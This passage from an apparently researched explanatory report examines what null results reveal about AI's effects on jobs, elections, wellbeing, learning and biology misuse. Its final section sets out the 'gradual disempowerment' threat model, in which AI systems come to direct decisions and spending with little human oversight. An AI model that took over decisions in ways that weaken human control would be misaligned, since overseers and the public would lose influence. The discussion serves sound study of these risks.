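It is also unclear how much of the puzzle, if any, was due to a lag. Oliner and Sichel pointed out in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of businesses' capital stock, so even very productive computers could not have added much to national growth. Solow's null result was therefore compatible with computers working well from the start. Economists also dispute the later recovery. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that, after allowing for the business cycle, productivity growth had sped up only in the manufacture of durable goods, which include computers themselves. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, found that where output per worker did rise in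 manufacturing industries that invested heavily in information technology, it rose because employment fell even faster than output. Growth in output per hour slowed again after 2004, to about 1.3% a year over the following decade.

### Trade with China

In the 1990s, most economists concluded that trade with poorer countries had done little harm to American workers. Paul Krugman estimated in 1995 that it had raised the wages of skilled workers relative to less skilled ones by about 3%. Later researchers found much larger losses by comparing local labour markets. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared 722 of them and attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. A 2016 study by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated total job losses from Chinese imports at 2.0 to 2.4 million between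 1999 and 2011, including losses at suppliers and local businesses.

The early estimates may have been right when they were made. Imports from China grew rapidly after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so economists in 1995 were measuring the effects of a much smaller volume of trade. They were also looking mainly at national wages, while the largest losses were in particular towns. Krugman later acknowledged that the 1990s consensus had missed both the coming surge in imports and the concentration of its effects.

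The later estimates have critics too. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found in 2019 that growing US exports had created enough jobs to offset much of the loss from Chinese imports. Zhi Wang and colleagues argued in 2018 that cheaper Chinese parts had helped American firms that used them, and that the net effect on local employment was positive. Comparing places shows which ones did worse, but by itself it can't show how many jobs the whole country lost.

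The case also suggests where to look for harm from AI, though that harm may be distributed differently across places. Kolko notes that many exposed occupations, such as office administration, are not especially concentrated in particular places. This could make it easier for displaced workers to find other jobs nearby, but it would also make local comparisons less useful, because fewer places would be unaffected.

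The three cases are also a biased sample. Economists remember electricity and computers because they eventually transformed production, and rarely cite technologies that kept disappointing as examples of a lag.

### How much of a six-year effect appears in two years

Suppose AI reduces employment in a group of occupations by 6% after six years. If the effect grows by the same amount each year, it is 1% after one year and 2% after two. Researchers who average over the first two years would therefore find a fall of 1%.

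If the effect instead grows with the square of time, its size after t years is

6 × (t/6)² = t²/6,

which is about 0.2% after one year and 0.7% after two. Averaged over the first two years, the effect is only about 0.2%. Growth of this kind is plausible if AI spreads to more firms each year while each firm also finds more uses for it.

The effect could also arrive early, for example if employers cut staff because they expect AI to improve. If the effect grows with the square root of time, quickly at first and then more slowly, its average over two years is 2.3%. The table shows what studies of different lengths would measure in each case.

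| Years covered by the study | Fast start (square root of time) | Straight line | Slow start (square of time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

With a standard error of 1 point, a two-year study would detect the fast-starting effect about 64% of the time, the straight-line effect about 17% of the time, and the slow-starting effect about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A two-year null is therefore fairly good evidence against a fast-starting effect but almost no evidence against a slow-starting one.

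Researchers can reduce the problem by looking only at the latest months, though these estimates are noisier. The Danish monthly estimates rule out effects on earnings larger than about 3% two years after ChatGPT's release. An effect just under that limit would reach about 9% after six years if it grew linearly, and about 27% if it grew with the square of time. The Danish data can't rule out either outcome without an assumption about how the effect grows, but they don't make either one likely.

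### The technology changes during the study

Early results can mislead because of rapid AI progress as well as lags. Many datasets describe the use of models much weaker than today's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress with a "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

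The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares these measurements with the end dates of the main datasets.

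| Date | Time horizon of a leading model | Data ending around then |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to March 2025 | About 1 hour | Danish earnings and hours, the American Community Survey, Eckhardt and Goldschlag's unemployment comparison |
| August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | Iscenko and Curto Millet's job adverts, the Budget Lab's first 33 months |
| January to March 2026 | About 5 hours, then about 12 | Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment comparison, the Budget Lab comparison that Meng and Chen re-estimated |
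| November 2026 | About a work week, on an updated set of tasks | None |

The most recent employment data, from payroll records and surveys of graduates, end in June and August 2026. Even these mostly describe work done with earlier models. If firms need three years to reorganise around a tool, no firm has had time to reorganise around the AI agents released in 2026.

A null result from 2024 is therefore evidence about the AI of 2024, and how well it applies to later models depends on how much they differ in practice from the earlier ones. Kolko gives the same warning about alarming results, which new capabilities could also make obsolete.

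Time horizons may exaggerate that difference. METR notes that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs involve working with other people and have goals that can't be scored automatically. The human completion times also come from people who, like new hires, have little background in the project, so an experienced employee might finish the same work sooner. For these reasons, METR says an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

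Statisticians have also questioned what time horizons mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes represented much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in how long people take on each task changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

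The gap between these tests and ordinary work may be even larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) examined data from OpenAI and Google about how AI performs on their own staff's work. He reports that, at a success rate of 80%, horizons projected from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 and 9 minutes. Faisal also describes a new METR task in which models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model came close.

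Surveys of workers also suggest that benefits have grown more slowly than test results. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the time horizon rose from about 1 hour to about 12. Over roughly the same year, the share of work hours that Americans reported saving with AI rose by only a third. Some of this gap may be a lag, since many workers were probably still using older tools or had not learned to use the new ones well.

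### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will still limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society without acting as independent agents.

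AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, for example, but new drugs must still pass clinical trials that take years. A study that found no effect of AI on the number of approved drugs would therefore reflect the length of trials more than AI's effect on discovery.

Kapoor and colleagues would expect early null results, so on their view these results are no sign that AI will matter little, though readers often find them reassuring. The lag can also change. Once they have identified a bottleneck, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether it can be eased, for example whether regulators could speed up drug testing, perhaps by using more computer simulation. If regulators or firms remove a bottleneck, the effects it held back could appear quickly.

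According to Kapoor and colleagues, many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics believe instead that sufficiently capable AI will remove such bottlenecks. For example, AI agents might redesign a firm's procedures, and new firms built around AI might replace slow ones. So far, the slow growth in reported time savings supports Kapoor and colleagues' view. But that growth was measured when AI mostly assisted individual workers, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if agents could reorganise whole firms.

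### How to test a claim about lags

If someone says that AI's effects will come later but doesn't say when, no null result can count against the claim, whether in 2026 or 2036. The historical cases don't solve this problem, because their lags range from eight to 40 years and an advocate can always choose a longer one.

The claim becomes testable if its advocates state in advance what they expect, by when and on which indicator. Suppose one forecaster predicts the straight-line path to a 6% fall in the earlier example, while another predicts the slow start. After four years, a study estimates an effect of zero with a standard error of 1 point. That estimate is about 7 times as probable if AI has no effect as under the straight-line forecast, but only 1.5 times as probable as under the slow-start forecast. If a six-year study with the same precision also estimates zero, the ratios rise to about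 90 for the straight-line forecast and 7 for the slow start. The slow-start forecaster can therefore reasonably ask to wait for more data after four years, but that request is much harder to justify after six.

Real forecasts are usually harder to check. As Humlum and Vestergaard note, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment did not come close to 10% within a year, so the fastest version of the forecast has failed, but the slowest could still come true by 2030. Starting from about 4% in May 2025, a straight-line rise to 10% over five years would have added 1.8 points by November 2026, while a rise proportional to the square of time would have added about half a point. Amodei's forecast does not specify a path, so we can't tell from current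 unemployment figures whether the five-year version is right.

Forecasts of small effects have a different weakness, which is that the effects may be too small to detect. Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) over ten years, or about 0.7% in total. Productivity growth often changes by more than a point from one year to the next, so nobody could distinguish such a small contribution from none. But if growth sped up by a full point and stayed there for a decade, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

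Forecasts of AI capabilities show why it is useful to attach dates to predictions and why the measure needs to stay stable. On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. METR's November result, about a work week, is also above her median, but the comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks by then, partly because the old ones could no longer separate the best models.

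People who expect a lag can also make predictions that researchers can check before the final effect arrives. If the J-curve explains the null results on productivity, firms that invested early in training and new procedures should pull ahead of similar firms that started later. If the threshold argument is right, employment should fall sharply in occupations where AI can do nearly every task, but much less where it can do half of them. Those who expect slow diffusion can also say in advance what would count against their view, for example how large a fall in white-collar hiring by 2028 would be too large for it to explain.

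## What do null results on elections, wellbeing, learning and misuse rule out?

Outside the labour market, researchers can often randomise who uses AI, which removes the trends that confound studies of jobs. But a randomised trial can still give a null result when AI has a large effect, for instance if the effect reaches the control group too, if the harm falls on very few people, or if participants hardly use the AI they receive.

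### Deepfakes in elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was amplifying that risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviews political deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video made with AI) from that year's elections. It concludes that political misinformation is not an AI problem and that technology is neither its cause nor its cure. Its writers had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so both they and the people who had warned of one had a stake in the answer.

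A review of known deepfakes can show how campaigns and pranksters used AI, but not how many votes the deepfakes changed, because nobody measured that. It also leaves out deepfakes that circulated only in private messages or fooled everyone who saw them, though this is no reason to assume there were many.

The evidence from 2024 counts against claims that deepfakes swung elections by many points, but it can't rule out a shift large enough to decide a close one. Donald Trump won Wisconsin that year by less than one percentage point, so moving half a per cent of voters from him to Kamala Harris would have reversed the result. Polls often miss by more than that, so nobody could detect such a shift by comparing them with the outcome. A randomised trial would need about 157,000 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in a candidate's support.

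In experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). This doesn't contradict the reassuring review, because everyone in an experiment's treated group reads the message, whereas most voters in a campaign never see it and those who do also hear from the other side. Suppose that talking to a persuasive chatbot changes the votes of 3% of the people who try it. If 5% of voters have such a conversation, 0.15% of all votes change, which no study would detect. If half of them do, 1.5% change, which could decide many elections. A null result from a year when few voters consulted chatbots is therefore weak evidence about a year when many do.

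Campaigns have since used AI more openly. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how John Reid, a candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI-generated version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him. In New York, Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake advert about his opponent and soon deleted it. Both men lost, but they might have lost by more without AI, so their defeats don't show that it had no effect.

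During the 2026 midterm campaign, The Express Tribune (2026) cited a Reuters review of adverts which found that Republicans appeared to use AI more often than Democrats. Political strategists and experts said the adverts seemed to work, although strategists have an interest in saying so. AI's influence may also be shifting to uses that a count of deepfakes would miss, as millions of people now use chatbots to find election information as well as to create it (Hendrix, 2026). These reports are evidence of how people used AI, but they appeared before the November vote and so cannot show how it affected the result.

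### What changing individual feeds can't show

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election are a precedent for interpreting null results about technology and politics. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics to change what randomly chosen users saw.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook showed the treated group fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These posts made up 36% of what the group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims.

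Nyhan and colleagues' null result is precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each attitude. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th.

However, the experiment changed little of the political content people saw. For the median Facebook user, explicitly political posts made up 6.9% of the feed, and about 55% of those came from like-minded sources. Cutting these like-minded political posts by a third changes little more than 1% of the feed. Nyhan and colleagues also reduced non-political posts from the same sources, because they thought such posts could carry political cues.

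Another experiment replaced the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks for each user, with one that showed the newest posts first. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more. Despite this large effect on behaviour, the change had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

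*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists several explanations the researchers proposed for the null results. Three months may have been too short. People with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked by the algorithm. Information also often has only small, temporary effects on opinions. For the same reason, AI content that matches human-written content in the persuasion experiments may still not be very persuasive.

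None of these experiments could measure what the algorithm does to politics as a whole. Suppose it favours angry posts, and politicians, journalists and activists respond by writing angrier ones. People with chronological feeds see those posts too, and people who have never used Facebook hear the same language on television. If this makes the whole country 5 points more hostile on a 100-point scale, and a person's own feed adds another 0.2, the experiments would measure only the 0.2.

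Within a week of the experiments' results being published, *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) objected that some readers were treating them as proof that social media does not encourage divisive content. The experiments had not tested this, but the objection is not evidence that the society-wide effect exists. Researchers would have to compare whole regions or countries to find out, and other trends could then confound the comparison. A trial that gives chatbots to some voters would have the same limitation, because it could not show how politics changes when campaigns, journalists and voters all use them.

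Critics also found that the feed used for comparison had changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, many meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original paper on chronological feeds did not report these changes. It found that the share of untrustworthy content was 41% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which made the algorithm appear to protect users from such content.

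Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency measures caused the whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown about 1.3 times (1/0.76) as much untrustworthy content without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. But the fall began on November 3, more than five weeks into the experiment, so the correction should be smaller. Bagchi and colleagues also caution that the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

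This criticism mainly concerns what people saw, not the null result on their attitudes. But it also means the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm in an unusual state, so the result may not apply to ordinary times. Studies of chatbots have the same problem, because companies often change the models behind them.

The experiments show that cutting like-minded content in people's own feeds for three months would have done little to reduce polarisation in 2020. This is evidence against a popular remedy, but it doesn't show how much social media had contributed to polarisation over the previous decade.

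### Four weeks with a chatbot

The best-known trial of chatbots and wellbeing is limited in a different way, because everyone in it used a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

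The assigned conditions had no significant effects, which is evidence that the type of conversation made little difference over four weeks. Every group had a chatbot, so the results can't be used to tell whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

The trial could detect moderate average differences in loneliness, but it would probably miss small ones. If a third of the participants used each mode, a comparison of two modes had about 327 people on each side. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.08 standard deviations, and the minimum detectable effect about 0.22. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would lower that minimum to about 0.13, if loneliness at the start and end had a correlation of 0.8. Even with this adjustment, it would be about 0.23 for a comparison between two of the nine combinations of mode and topic, which had about 109 people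 each.

Fang and colleagues did find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But they did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both may be true. This correlation is compatible with the null result because they concern different questions.

404 Media, a technology news outlet, reports that a later trial tested whether chatbots could reduce loneliness among new college students. Only texting with another person, even a randomly chosen stranger, had a significant effect. The trial could therefore detect some change in loneliness, which makes its null result for chatbots more informative. That result counts against hopes that chatbots will cure loneliness as well as against fears of rapid harm. But a significant effect for texting with a person and a non-significant one for chatbots don't by themselves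 show that the two effects differ, because the estimates may be close together on either side of the significance threshold.

### The rule of three

Averages reveal little about severe but rare harms, such as a psychiatric crisis brought on by conversations with a chatbot. Suppose that none of the 981 participants suffered such a harm. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that remains compatible with the data at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

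(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 981 people, the limit is 3/981, or about 3 in 1,000. Among a billion users, that rate would be about three million people.

Three million is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But even if the risk were 1 in 10,000, which would mean 100,000 cases among a billion users, a trial of 981 people would have a 91% chance of containing none. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, researchers would have to follow 300,000 people without seeing a case.

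The calculation also assumes that the participants resemble ordinary users. If people in fragile mental health are less likely to join a trial, or if researchers exclude them for their safety, the limit for the wider population could be higher. The limit also covers only the four weeks of the trial, so it does not rule out harms that take months to develop.

In practice, researchers need even larger samples, because people also have crises that have nothing to do with AI. If 3 in 1,000 people would have one during the study anyway, and chatbots doubled that risk, a trial would need about 7,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

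The same background rate makes individual stories of harm hard to interpret. If 1 in 1,000 adults had a crisis in any given month, a million out of a billion chatbot users would have one that month even if chatbots harmed nobody. Some would probably have discussed their problems with a chatbot beforehand. Researchers can use case reports to spot a harm that small trials would miss, but without a comparison group they can't tell how often AI causes it.

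### A tutor that pupils seldom used

An education trial can give pupils an AI system without getting them to use it much. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year experiment in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The experiment randomly assigned one or two grades in each school to practise on Khan Academy, a learning website, during their existing remedial maths sessions. These pupils could ask for help from Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in most schools included maths software without a conversational AI.

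Across the whole programme, the estimated effect on maths scores in the first year was 0.020 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.05 to +0.09. In the second year it was 0.084, and the interval only just excluded zero. A reader who saw only the first year's result might have concluded that the programme did nothing. The difference between the two years was not itself statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the programme improved.

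Whether the AI tutor contributed anything is much less clear, because the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. In other research on the same website without the tutor, the average gain per hour was about 0.005, and 0.009 in the classrooms that used practice time most efficiently.

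Pupils also rarely consulted the tutor. In the second year, 96% messaged it at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Many messages were clicks on suggested prompts or short answers to the tutor's questions. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

To see how much this could dilute an effect, suppose hypothetically that pupils who consulted the tutor after every mistake would gain an extra 0.20 standard deviations a year, and that the gain is proportional to use. At 17% use, the gain would be 0.20 × 0.17, or 0.034 standard deviations. The second-year estimate had a standard error of 0.041, so a comparison with that precision would detect the gain only about 13% of the time.

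More participants can compensate for low use, but the number needed rises quickly. If an effect shrinks to 17% of its size, a trial needs 1/0.17², or about 35 times, as many participants to detect it equally well. Use can be even lower. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. At two minutes out of sixty, a trial needs 900 times as many participants.

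Researchers can estimate the effect of full use by dividing the measured effect by the share of use, but this also widens the confidence interval. In the Tennessee trial, the second-year interval extends about 0.08 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and dividing by the share of use, 0.17, increases that to almost half a standard deviation. So even if researchers knew exactly how much of the gain came from ordinary practice, the trial could not rule out that a fully used AI tutor would match a human tutor, who typically raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations.

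Studies that made sure pupils used an AI tutor have found larger effects. Oreopoulos and Low cite a programme in Ghana that added two weekly sessions with a conversational maths tutor and raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. Such results show what a tutor can do under favourable conditions, though pupils in Ghana may also have had less help to begin with.

Although low use diluted the effect, the diluted effect is what a school district needs to know when deciding whether to buy the tutor, because it shows what happens when ordinary pupils get access. Pupils may also have ignored the tutor because it didn't help them much. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged it. Anyone who argues that AI tutoring would work if pupils used it more therefore also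 has to explain how to get them to use it.

### When almost everyone fails

The main problem in misuse research has been that so few participants succeed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

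Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The table shows this result alongside what the researchers expected when they planned the trial and a separate forecast from experts and experienced forecasters. The intervals for the two predictions use a standard formula and the same group sizes.

| Basis | Completed with internet only | Completed with AI and internet | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
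|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 1.3 to 3.7 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 | 1.1 to 4.6 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The interval for the actual result is compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. It is this wide because the precision of a ratio depends mainly on the number of successes, not the number of participants. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

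√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65,

and the terms for the four and five successes account for nearly all of it. If just two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had too little statistical power. Given the internet group's success rate, they estimate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They chose these effect sizes separately from the trial's results, so the calculation doesn't assume that the estimated effect is the true one.

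Partial progress was more informative than final success. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a model that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval is also consistent with no effect, and the researchers chose the analysis after they knew how few people had finished.

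The null result is still strong evidence against the predictions. With four successes among 77 people, the 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, far below the 27% that forecasters expected. The data also exclude an increase of more than about 6 percentage points in the share of novices who finish. Mid-2025 models did not make these tasks easy for most beginners in eight weeks.

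The trial can't exclude a doubling of the success rate. An increase from 2% to 4% would be a minor improvement for a school, but for misuse it could double the number of people capable of causing serious harm. The trial also can't show what beginners could do with the more capable models of late 2026, or with more practice at using them.

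## Why might a loss of human influence not show in ordinary statistics?

The studies described so far looked for changes in outcomes such as jobs, pay, votes and test scores. Some researchers worry that even while all of these outcomes improve, people could become disempowered, meaning that they lose the ability to influence the decisions and institutions that shape their lives.

### Why institutions serve people

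*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and police and soldiers willing to follow orders. Companies need workers and customers. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP went to labour.

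AI could reduce institutions' need for people. If AI systems do most of the work, companies need fewer workers, and governments can tax AI profits instead of wages. An AI system that replaces a police officer may carry out an unjust order that the officer might have refused. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors, so even reluctant managers would feel pressure to hand over decisions. Over time, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

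Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that depend on oil revenue. Rulers who don't need taxes can ignore taxpayers and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But the comparison is inconclusive. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but its government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, schools and police. The argument concerns a time when AI could do most of that work.

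The argument is based on reasoning about incentives rather than new data. Kulveit and colleagues presented a version of it at a machine learning conference in 2025 as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a viewpoint.

### How prosperity could hide the loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay well off but lose their share of influence. Absolute disempowerment would show in ordinary statistics, but relative disempowerment might not. Suppose people direct $90 of every $100 spent in an economy, and AI systems direct the other $10 with little supervision. The economy then quadruples, and people direct $160 of every $400. Their spending has risen by 78%, so GDP and income are up, and satisfaction probably is too. But their share of spending has fallen from 90% to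 40%, and companies now have more reason to cater to AI systems than to people.

Politics could also look normal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that formal authority could persist after people had lost effective influence. A minister might sign as many decisions as before, even though AI systems had drafted them and the officials who could have challenged them had left. The paper also distinguishes people's current influence from the probability that they will keep or regain it. Even a perfect measure of current influence would not show that probability.

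Influence is hard to observe because it concerns what would happen if people wanted something other than what they are getting. A trade union that could win a strike looks the same in the statistics as one that would lose, until somebody calls a strike. If a city's AI planning system proposes what residents want, nobody finds out whether they could have stopped a plan they disliked. Satisfaction scores could stay high even if residents had lost the power to change the plans, because the surveys measure only whether people like the results.

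Benefits to individuals can also hide a loss to the group. In an economic model described by MIT, each person gains from accurate AI advice but has less reason to learn independently, so the community's shared knowledge shrinks. People can still be better off overall when the AI is moderately accurate, but when it is very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. In both cases, users asked whether the advice had helped them could truthfully say yes.

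### When one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to protect people's influence over another can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose AI replaces most paid work, and people vote for a government that taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. Household income holds up, so the usual statistics show no problem. But citizens now depend on the government for their income, and the government depends on AI companies for its revenue. The companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

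How far such losses spread depends on how strongly each one leads to the next. As an illustration, suppose that losing 1 point of influence in the economy causes a further loss of k points through politics and culture, which causes another k² points, and so on. If k is between −1 and 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

If k is 0.5, the total loss is 2 points. If k is 0.9, the total is 10 points, and if k is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until people have no influence left to lose. If people push back, k is negative, and at −0.5 the total is two-thirds of a point. Nobody has measured anything like k for a real society.

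In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose jobs or autonomy may organise, strike or demand new laws, and countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but suggest that AI-assisted surveillance and policing could suppress it. Jedlička thinks AI could instead provoke major social conflict, which would be easier to see than a quiet loss of influence.

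### Four proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues list indicators that might reveal disempowerment. A good one would change when people lose influence and stay steady when they don't.

One proposal is to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, but this requires deciding what counts as AI's share. An accounting firm with revenue of $5 million might pay $100,000 a year for AI. AI's share is 2% of revenue if measured by spending, but one could equally argue for 40% if the firm would lose that much of its revenue without AI. If the price of AI then halves, the spending measure falls to 1%, although the firm needs AI as much as before. A high share is also weak evidence about who is in control, since farmers still decide what to plant even though machines do nearly all the ploughing on modern farms.

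The share of major corporate decisions that AI makes is closer to a measure of influence, provided researchers can tell who really made them. Suppose a bank requires its staff to approve every loan decision that AI recommends, and they override 1% of the recommendations. This could mean that the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and staff catch half of its mistakes, or that it is wrong in 10% of cases and staff catch only a tenth, in which case their approval is barely a check on the AI.

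Researchers could also count how much widely consumed culture people create, though they would have to decide how to classify a novel whose author used AI at every stage. Even a clear count could mislead them about human influence. If musicians write songs mainly to suit a recommendation algorithm, people create all the music but have less say over what succeeds. Conversely, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that AI could produce most culture while people still determine what sells, as long as they have the money.

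The fourth proposal is to measure the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. But tax codes became hard to read long before ChatGPT, and chatbots may help citizens understand them. A simple law can also take away more influence than a complicated one. For example, a single sentence allowing a ministry's AI system to set everyone's benefits would add very little to the measured complexity.

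Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how effectively elections and other democratic mechanisms influence results, which is closer to what matters. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried to measure this using 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* cites this result to question the assumption that institutions served people reasonably well before AI. The result also makes further loss harder to measure, because an indicator already close to zero has little room to fall. However, later critics found that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of the questions, so few cases could show whose views counted for more.

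### Heavy use can increase influence

Adoption figures are easier to collect, but they don't track disempowerment, because heavy use of AI can give people more influence. A patient might use a chatbot to challenge an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, while the insurer uses AI to refuse more claims. Both count as adoption, but the first increases the patient's influence and the second reduces it. Programmers who let AI write all their code may be building things they couldn't have built alone, or they may be approving software they don't understand. Researchers would have to interview them or watch them work to tell which.

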